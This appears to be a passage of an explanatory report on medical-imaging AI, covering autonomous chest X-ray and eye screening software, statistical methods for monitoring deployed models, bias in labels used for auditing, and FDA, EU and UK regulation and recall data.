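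Only the third model is deferral. The other two divide the task and keep a radiologist on every scan, so they save less reading, but a person can still notice a disease. Radiologists can still rely too much on the AI under these two models. For example, a radiologist may trust an AI summary of the patient's history that leaves out an old cancer, and checking the summary means going back to the records.

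The argument from bias has merit, but the evidence that assistance fails comes largely from experiments. In MASAI, the strongest trial so far, radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks found more cancers than those working without AI. No comparable trial has shown that separating the roles works better. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that hospitals should test their models in pilot programmes and publish the results, and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

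In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, neuroradiologist Rishi Seth objects to removing the radiologist at all. Seth argues that besides finding abnormalities, someone must decide what they mean for a patient with a particular history. Seth worries most that if no radiologist reads the scan, the hospital, the referring doctor and the software company can each blame the others for a mistake. The savings would also be small, since by Seth's figure radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs.

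Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so an argument for keeping radiologists suits the company's business. The point about responsibility is still strong. But laws or contracts could settle who is liable, and Seth thinks autonomous reading will probably become viable in time, so this is an argument about when to allow it. The point about context is weaker for normal scans, which hospitals most want to hand over to AI. Cost also matters less than Seth suggests in places where the problem is a shortage of radiologists.

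*Beyond autonomy*, a journal article, argues for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors. But it cites a study in which highly skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI support because they gave up correct judgments when the AI disagreed. That finding seems to support having clinicians and AI work separately more than having them work as a team.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Software has diagnosed diabetic eye disease on its own in the United States since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR. The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified which camera to use. The software could only refer the patient to an eye specialist or advise another screening in 12 months.

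In the trial of 900 people behind that decision, the software missed about one in eight people it should have referred. That miss rate would be alarming for a fast-growing cancer, but diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years. Screening again after 12 months gives another chance to catch a missed case, unless the patient takes the clear result as a reason not to return.

The tradeoffs of deferral are also different here, because many patients would not be examined at all without the software, and missing one case in eight is much better than missing all of them. Access was a theme of the American Academy of Ophthalmology's October 2026 meeting. *AAO 2026* (Bonavitacola, 2026) reports that Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham presented cases there in which AI could reduce inequalities in eye care.

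Newer products are easier to use outside an eye clinic. In September 2026, AEYE Health announced the publication of trials of software that works with portable and tabletop cameras and needs one picture of each eye. The company's release, *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026), gives an "imageability" of 99%, meaning that the software could assess nearly everyone. If clinics can match that, they will avoid much of the trouble that rejected photographs caused in Thailand.

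### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022. The software signs off normal chest X-rays and sends the rest to a radiologist. It is certified as class IIb, the second-highest of the European Union's four risk classes for medical devices.

The limits on ChestLink are fairly strict. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it is for adults and may close only X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal. Sectra recommends it for hospitals that have already used it in a semi-autonomous mode. Before that, Oxipit analyses up to a couple of years of the hospital's own X-rays and reports to estimate how many ChestLink could clear with high certainty. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, the company evaluates the software again after installing it, before letting it work alone. These steps would show if a hospital's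 machines or patients didn't suit the software from the start, but they wouldn't catch later changes.

Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Independent figures point to the lower end. A Danish study of 1,529 patients, reported by AuntMinnie in 2023, found that the software could remove up to 28% of normal X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation in which clinicians had judged 37,048 of 82,761 X-rays (45%) to be normal. If the software cleared 28% of those, radiologists would have about one in eight fewer X-rays to read. The share should be higher where most people are healthy, such as at workplace check-ups. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that uses ChestLink to check drivers and other workers.

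Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, said the team could not find any X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. But the software cleared fewer than 428 normal X-rays, since that figure is 28% of all the patients, many of whom had abnormal X-rays. Even if it had cleared 428 without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be 0.7%, or about one in 140. Oxipit claims a sensitivity of 99.9%, which would mean clearing one abnormal X-ray in 1,000. Testing that claim properly would take many thousands of abnormal X-rays and a reference standard better than the original reports, since radiologists miss things too.

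By the end of 2026, autonomous chest X-ray reading was an established product in Europe. Sectra, a large supplier of imaging software, has bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. American regulators have moved in a different direction, granting a breakthrough designation to an Aidoc tool that writes preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation can speed up review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool.

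Vara's certification in September 2026 extended autonomous reading to mammograms within organised screening programmes. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a monitoring system sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in the site's X-ray machines. The best evidence on misses comes from the German PRAIM study, in which radiologists found 20 cancers among more than 130,000 exams that Vara's software had tagged as normal. That is fewer than one in 6,500, but the count leaves out interval cancers, and radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully. If nobody reads those exams, a missed cancer will be found only when the woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screening.

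## How is a deployed system watched for failure?

When software closes an exam that no radiologist will see, nobody would notice if it started making more mistakes. Even a radiologist who checks every exam sees too few of the software's errors to spot a trend. Hospitals therefore need to collect evidence about the software's performance while it is in use. Few companies seem to plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

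Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring needs separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether the software has become less accurate. A hospital can run the first test almost at once from the scans and scores, but for the second it has to know which patients had the disease.

| Signal | Needs the true diagnosis? | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the scans, such as scanner model and settings | No | A new machine produces images the software has never met |
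| Missing or late data | No | Scans stop reaching the software |
| Scores and flag rate | No | An upgrade raises everyone's score |
| Disagreement with clinicians | No, but it needs their verdict | The software starts marking a harmless feature |
| Calibration | Yes | Patients who score 50% have the disease only 30% of the time |
| Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Yes | The software misses more cancers |

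### How quickly each signal reveals a fault

Suppose a breast screening unit wants to notice when a rate changes from p₀ to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If it knows the old rate well, the number of cases it needs is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, this gives:

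| Change | Cases needed | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 69 cancers | 11,500 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 253 cancers | 42,000 |
| Flag rate rises from 10% to 30% | 20 women | 20 |
| Flag rate rises from 10% to 12% | 1,471 women | 1,471 |

A unit that screens 100 women a day would reach the 20 women in a morning, but would need 115 working days to reach 11,500. It would then have to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear, so it would learn about the fall in sensitivity roughly two and a half years after the fall began.

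A unit that tested every batch of 20 women at the 5% level would have a false alarm about every four days, so it would want a stricter limit. Even with a limit strict enough to give one false alarm in 1,000 batches, the unit would need only about 50 women to notice a rise from 10% to 30%.

However, the flag rate can't show whether accuracy fell. A jump to 30% might mean that an upgrade had shifted the scores, as happened in Aberdeen, or that the clinic had started seeing higher-risk women, in which case the software might be working correctly.

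The flag rate is also nearly useless for noticing that screening software has begun to miss more cancers. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the software flags six fewer of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women. This would lower a flag rate of 10% to 9.94%, and by the same formula the unit would need to screen about 1.5 million women to detect the drop.

Missed cases are easier to notice where the condition is common. Suppose that in a hospital where 14% of the hips were broken, the hip-fracture model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%, as it did at Stanford. If specificity stayed the same, the model would flag about 10.9% of X-rays, down from about 13.8%. The hospital could notice that drop within about 840 X-rays, though it would still have to find out why.

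Disagreement with clinicians is more closely related to accuracy, but it doesn't show who was right. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users in Moscow disagreed with one product in 1,745 of 8,406 feedback responses, or 20.8%. A falling disagreement rate could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped questioning it.

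### Four systems followed after release

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use during that time. Kopanitsa compared each system's results before release with its results in the first six months of use and afterwards.

System A predicted which hospital patients would deteriorate, System B predicted sepsis, and System C helped specialists diagnose outpatients from laboratory results. Only System D used imaging. It took measurements from CT and MR scans and predicted whether the patient would have a bad outcome within 30 days.

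| System | AUC before release, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same three stages |
|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D (imaging) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread about as widely as the true risks, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have a true risk of about 83%, and patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of about 11%.

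Kopanitsa concludes that calibration decayed before ranking did. This fits Systems A and B well. The AUC hardly moved in their first six months, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen little wrong, even though its staff were acting on misleading risk estimates.

The conclusion fits the imaging system poorly. System D's slope ended closest to 1, but its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four, and a new threshold could not fully repair that loss.

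Kopanitsa also looked for possible early warning signals. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more of the expected inputs were missing at the time of prediction. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff notes. Calibration was also worse when data arrived late in three systems, though not clearly in System C. In the imaging system, calibration was most strongly associated with changes in which inputs were available. Its missing inputs came partly from failures to extract measurements from the scans. Changes in patient demographics had little or no association with calibration in any system.

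Missing and late data are useful for monitoring because a hospital can see them immediately, without waiting for outcomes. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for System A, one to four weeks for System D and two to eight weeks for System C. According to Kopanitsa, changes in the data came before the drop in performance or alongside it.

These associations don't show that missing data caused the decline. Each system contributed only about 20 months of data, and two things that both get worse over that period will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Kopanitsa's combined analysis allowed for a general trend over time, but it covered only four systems. The systems are also anonymous, so other hospitals can't check whether their own products are similar. And because the study excluded systems that had been retrained or adjusted, its results may be worse than what happens under active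 maintenance.

Decay is therefore a risk to check for, not a certainty. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. Those pairs came from many fields, so the figure can't be used to predict how many medical products will decay.

### What hospitals do in practice

The simplest check is to count how often the software runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures, review trends weekly and question users once a year.

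The weekly count dropped to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the scanner's text label for a type of brain scan, so the hospital's system no longer recognised those scans as ones to send. In the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had disconnected the algorithm. Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so testing them on stored scans would not have revealed the problem.

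Another alert came when use of an algorithm that measures body composition rose sharply one week. A new user had been clicking on its results by mistake while looking for those of a different algorithm. Cook and colleagues rewrote their training materials in response. Most of the algorithms monitored at the Mayo Clinic outline organs or process images, so its experience is less informative about monitoring software that makes diagnoses.

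*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, groups the same range of problems under people, process and product. It advises hospitals to check whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes every relevant scan promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. Between full audits, hospitals can track quick substitutes such as the share of scans the software flags.

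One of the College's illustrations shows how a report can be delayed even if the software has perfect sensitivity on every scan it is meant to read. An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans up the reading list. The software is not approved for children, so it doesn't prioritise the scan of a child with a bleed in the brain. The radiographer sees the bleed but says nothing, assuming the software will flag it, and the report comes hours late.

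To check accuracy, the College suggests auditing the software first in shadow mode and again once clinicians can see its results. In its example, if the rate at which radiologists and the AI disagree on collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, the hospital should review those cases and monitor the software more closely. The College leaves sample sizes to each hospital, but distinguishing 3% from 8% with the error rates used above would take about 256 cases per audit. With 50 cases in each, the hospital would be comparing one or two disagreements with four.

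American hospitals can pool their data. The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) describes Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports for findings such as bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lung and broken necks. Each hospital can compare its figures with national ones for the same kind of task, which should help locate faults. If agreement falls at only one hospital, the cause is probably a local scanner or routine. A fall at every hospital using the same product would suggest a bad update.

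According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, commercial language models extract the findings from each report, because radiologists' wording varies too much for simpler methods. The College calls the result "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. It tests and monitors the models, which is necessary because a change in the language model could look like a change in the imaging software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that grade clinical notes written by other AI systems. It cites an audit in which changing only the grading model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Extracting a finding from a report is much easier, so the effect should be smaller there.

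When a disease is rare, high agreement can hide serious failures, just as high accuracy can. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity and the number of missed cases alongside agreement.

### Deciding when to stop

Monitoring is of little use unless someone acts on it. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of tiered alerts that doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. The system tracks whether the scans and the software's outputs stay stable over time, and how far the outputs have moved from a baseline recorded when the hospital began using the software. When diagnoses are late or missing, staff can use the software's uncertainty estimate for each scan to choose which to review first.

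A hospital can measure how much the system's outputs have shifted with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outputs have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. A rise in the flag rate from 10% to 30% gives a divergence of about 0.05. A fall from 30% to 10% gives the same number, so staff still have to look at the outputs to see what happened.

In an example from Venugopal and colleagues, a scanner receives a software update in week 6 and the divergence crosses its limit in week 7. Staff investigate, pause the AI and reverse the change for that scanner in week 8. They trace the fault to how the system prepares images for the AI, correct it and test again, all without needing to know whether any patient had the disease. By week 10 the divergence is back to normal.

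*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes two views of what monitoring is for: repeating the original accuracy test, or limiting how many patients a faulty model affects. The second view favours pausing the AI early when radiologists can easily read the scans without it, even if the evidence is thin and the AI may still be as accurate as ever. The case for an early pause is less clear when the AI is itself a safeguard. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a system that routes urgent cases could remove a protection, and advise checking the fallback before the system is released.

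Professional guidance leaves each hospital to set its own limits. The American College of Radiology tells practices to define stop rules, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, with a plan for returning to the previous version. The paper also advises against retraining a model every time the data shift, because retraining may not fix the cause, as with the mislabelled brain scans at the Mayo Clinic.

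### Checking a new version

Software updates are one change a hospital can prepare for, because companies release them regularly. If the hospital runs the old and new versions on the same scans, any difference in the results must come from the software.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that compared two versions of a tool for measuring lung nodules. The two versions found a different number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison didn't require diagnoses, but without them it couldn't show which version was right.

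A fixed test set with known diagnoses can show whether an update has made a system worse. The British breast screening programme has long used one to check its human readers, who judge sets of difficult mammograms every year in a scheme called PERFORMS. Researchers ran two successive versions of Lunit's Insight MMG on 600 of these cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and specificity was 87.4% and 88.2%. So the update had not made the software noticeably worse. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* also reports that the newer version had higher sensitivity than the human readers.

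This kind of check takes days instead of years because the outcomes are already known. But it can't reveal a fault that comes from a hospital's own machines. In Aberdeen the images changed while the AI stayed the same, so its results on a fixed set of old images would not have changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend pairing fixed cases with fresh ones for this reason. They also warn that a hidden test set stops being independent once developers use the results to guide revisions. A company that keeps adjusting its software until it passes may end up with software that suits those 600 mammograms in particular.

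### How the AI affects the labels used to judge it

Radiologists' reports usually stand in for the diagnosis because they are available within hours. But once radiologists can see the AI's output, their reports partly reflect it. If the AI misses a tumour and the radiologist therefore misses it too, the two agree, and the case counts as a correct negative.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers caught 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. These figures give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose 100 women have cancer, radiologists report every cancer the AI flags, and the hospital scores the AI against those reports.

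| AI's true sensitivity | Share of its misses that radiologists catch | Cancers in the reports | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 97 | 93% |
| 80% | 71% | 94 | 85% |
| 80% | 39% | 88 | 91% |
| 80% | 0% | 80 | 100% |

The AI appears to perform better as radiologists rely on it more. If its true sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% while radiologists came to depend on it, the hospital would see measured sensitivity fall only from 93% to 91% and would probably ignore the change. The College's audit of collapsed-lung software has this weakness because experts review only the cases where the AI and the report disagree. Assess-AI has the same weakness wherever radiologists see the AI's result before writing their reports.

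Later evidence, such as a biopsy, is a better check on the AI, but the AI's output can still bias this evidence. Women whom the AI flags are more likely to be called back and have a biopsy, so doctors find their cancers sooner than those of women whom it clears.

When software predicts a future event, treatment can change whether that event happens. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Staff give the high-risk patients more follow-up care. If the care works, fewer of those patients return, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. This could explain some of the decay that Kopanitsa measured. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act on high-risk patients, had the largest falls in calibration slope, and successful treatment of those patients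 would lower the slope even if the predictions had not become worse. Kopanitsa acknowledges that the study did not model this effect.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one remedy, hold-out sets, which are groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes provide a fair test of the model, but doctors may be unwilling to ignore a warning about a patient to keep the data clean.

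Imaging offers an easier check, because a second person can read the same scan later without affecting the patient's care. The hospital picks scans at random and gives them to a radiologist who sees neither the AI's output nor the original report. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend blinding auditors because of the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They also want the sample to include cases on which the AI and the clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. A blind reader can find a disease that both missed, which counting their disagreements would not reveal. If the blind readers disagree with the AI much more often than the original readers did, the original readers are probably deferring to it.

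Blinded readers miss things too, so the hospital will still somewhat overestimate the AI's sensitivity, as in the second row of the table. The larger problem is the number of second readings needed when a disease is rare. If one head scan in ten shows a bleed, 1,000 second readings will cover about 100 bleeds, enough to notice a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The same number of screening mammograms would contain about six cancers. Breast screening therefore has to rely mainly on interval cancers, which are slow to appear but don't depend on anyone's opinion of the original mammogram.

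How a hospital divides scan reading between radiologists and AI also affects what it can learn about the AI's mistakes. When a radiologist reads each scan before seeing the AI's result, every reading serves as a blind check without extra work. When the AI closes scans alone, the hospital saves the most work but has the least evidence, because no radiologist has judged those scans. It would have to re-read 3,000 closed X-rays and find no missed disease to be 95% confident that the AI misses disease in fewer than one in 1,000 of the X-rays it closes. If the AI closes 50 X-rays a day and the hospital re-reads one in ten, this would take 600 days.

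## What do regulators require, and what do incident reports reveal?

Professional guidance leaves most monitoring to hospitals, but a single hospital often has too few patients to notice quickly that its software has become less accurate. The company that makes the software could notice sooner because it sells to many hospitals. The regulator determines how thoroughly the company must check the software before and after selling it.

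### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled devices are in the middle one. To sell such a device, a company usually needs a 510(k) clearance. The company must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

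Two other routes are harder. A company whose device has no predicate can make a De Novo request, but it must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Few AI products take either route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted 691 devices, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

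The company must also state what the device is for, and the FDA's decision covers only that use. For example, the FDA's authorisation of the eye-screening software IDx-DR specified the patients' minimum age and which camera to use. If the FDA has cleared software to move suspected brain bleeds up the reading list, a hospital that treats every unflagged scan as normal is using the software in a way the FDA never assessed.

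A 510(k) clearance does not require a company to test its software prospectively on patients, show that patients benefit, or try it at the hospitals that will buy it. The predicate may not have had such tests either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Suppose each of five successive products is two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. A test on 150 diseased patients could easily miss each drop, but the fifth product would be ten points less sensitive than the original. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices that contained no AI, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite.

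The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each decision, but many of these summaries give little detail. Lin and colleagues read 691 of them and found that 166 gave the device's sensitivity, six described a randomised trial and three reported outcomes for patients. The median test size was 300 people or cases among the summaries that reported it. These figures probably make the evidence look weaker than it was, because companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries show. Some of the devices also don't diagnose anything, so sensitivity doesn't apply to them. But a hospital deciding whether the software suits its patients usually has only the public evidence.

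### Changing a model after clearance

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A company normally has to file again if it changes the device significantly. This suits a hip implant better than software whose developer could improve it every few months.

Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it will make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. The company can then release any update the plan covers without another submission. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its model on images from new makes of scanner if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of 1,000 X-rays. An update that detects an additional disease would fall outside that plan.

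Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, has a change control plan. The FDA cleared the software in February 2026 after the company tested it alone and in a study with several readers. According to the company's account in Imaging Technology News, qXR-Detect is the only chest X-ray product of its type with such a plan, which should give hospitals the latest version of the algorithm. The announcement doesn't list the permitted changes, which a hospital would need to know to decide what to check after an update.

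These plans make it easier to fix a faulty model, but they cover only changes the company makes. In Aberdeen the AI stayed the same while the X-ray units received new software, so a change control plan would not have prompted anyone to retest the AI.

### What American companies must do after a sale

The main duty is to report harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

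The FDA can also order a company to collect data on a device in use. But according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a think-tank paper, the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. But the draft, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, also says that the FDA generally does not require such a plan in a 510(k) submission unless monitoring is already a special condition for that type of device. The plan may be necessary for a De Novo request and can be a condition of premarket approval. Only about 3% of the devices in Lin's study had taken either of these two routes, where the requirements are firmer.

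In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. The FDA proposed no new rules but asked what people measure, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls.

The FDA has taken more concrete steps since, though it has still not imposed a general duty to measure accuracy. Congress ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, said the FDA had given the organisation a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3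 December. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). It will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will take some time.

The FDA is handling generative AI, which includes chatbots and models that draft reports, separately. The Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor such devices. The FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The paper drew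 more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

### Europe and Britain

European law requires manufacturers to plan more. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires every manufacturer to plan how it will collect and analyse data about its device in use. For devices above the lowest risk class, which include most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must also write periodic safety reports. Private organisations called notified bodies check these devices before sale, whereas in the United States the FDA checks them itself. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, adds safety requirements for AI models.

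Great Britain introduced similar surveillance duties in June 2025, and they apply to devices with either British or European certification. So a company that sells the same mammogram software in the EU, Great Britain and the United States needs a surveillance plan for the first two markets, but may not need one for the US. British and American regulators were still working on suitable frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

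A duty to plan does not require measuring sensitivity at each hospital, and there is little evidence on whether the European rules catch more failures. Some evidence comes from the safety notices that manufacturers must issue in Europe when they correct a device already in use. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 FDA-authorised AI devices in the notices of 18 European countries, including Britain, and in MAUDE.

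| Where the device appeared | Devices | Later or earlier recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| American reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Only 16 of the 77 devices with a known problem appeared in both systems, so a regulator that reads only its own records will miss many problems. However, some of the 36 devices may not be sold in Europe, which would explain their absence from the European notices. The last row is more worrying because the researchers found neither a report nor a notice for about half of the 43 recalled devices.

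### How many devices have reports or recalls

Three studies give similar totals, which is unsurprising because they cover many of the same devices.

| Study | Devices | With reports in MAUDE | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 36 (5.2%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | not counted | 60 (6.3%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 52 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |

A recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals send the product back. For software, it is often a correction or a warning.

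Recalls tend to come early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 79 of 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. In Ren's study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, which is probably too low because many of the devices were only a year or two old and their later recalls had not happened yet. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues estimated the share of devices recalled within a given time, which was 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Many devices evidently reach the market with faults that more testing might have found.

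Both studies also tested whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. In Ren's raw figures, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the year of clearance, the specialty and the type of company.

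The link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled is plausible, but other differences between devices may explain much of it. Many products on the FDA's list are machines with AI inside, such as CT scanners, and a company may recall a scanner because of a faulty locking mechanism. In Ren's data, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Once the researchers accounted for this and other factors, the gap in recall rates between devices with and without a study shrank. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

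Lee and colleagues found an even stronger link between recalls and the type of company that made the device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Large publicly traded companies may also sell more scanners, and more of each product, so more users can find a fault.

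### Why a crash gets reported and a missed cancer doesn't

MAUDE contains almost nothing about the failures that earlier sections described. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Only two reports concerned software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, a category with its own code in the FDA's system.

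Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and nothing in the text of either suggested that the device was responsible. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The glucose monitor may have so many reports because it is faulty or popular, or because its maker is conscientious about reporting.

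Better forms would fix some of this, but not the main problem, which is that a report describes one event. Some faults are obvious from one event. For example, two of the reports concerned a patient-monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, and anyone expecting an alert could tell that something had broken.

A wrong diagnosis is different, because even good software makes some. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a fall in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the number of missed cancers from six to 12. Each one may be found a year or two later, at a different hospital, and a doctor who looks back at the mammogram cannot tell whether the software would have missed that cancer anyway. None of the 12 is clearly a malfunction, so there may be nothing to report.

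Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If software gives an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out to be healthy, the software may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Only someone with all 100 results can see this, and the reporting system collects them one at a time, if at all.

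Clinicians may also not bother to report software that is merely unhelpful. Doctors can ignore a triage tool that doesn't help them, and no one is required to tell the FDA that a product is useless.

Wrong diagnoses occasionally reach the database. In January 2019 a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and the result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, a further scan showed the result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for an urgent procedure. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. The error was discovered because the patient fell ill and somebody connected the illness with the earlier result. People have much less reason to make that connection when the missed disease is a slow-growing cancer.

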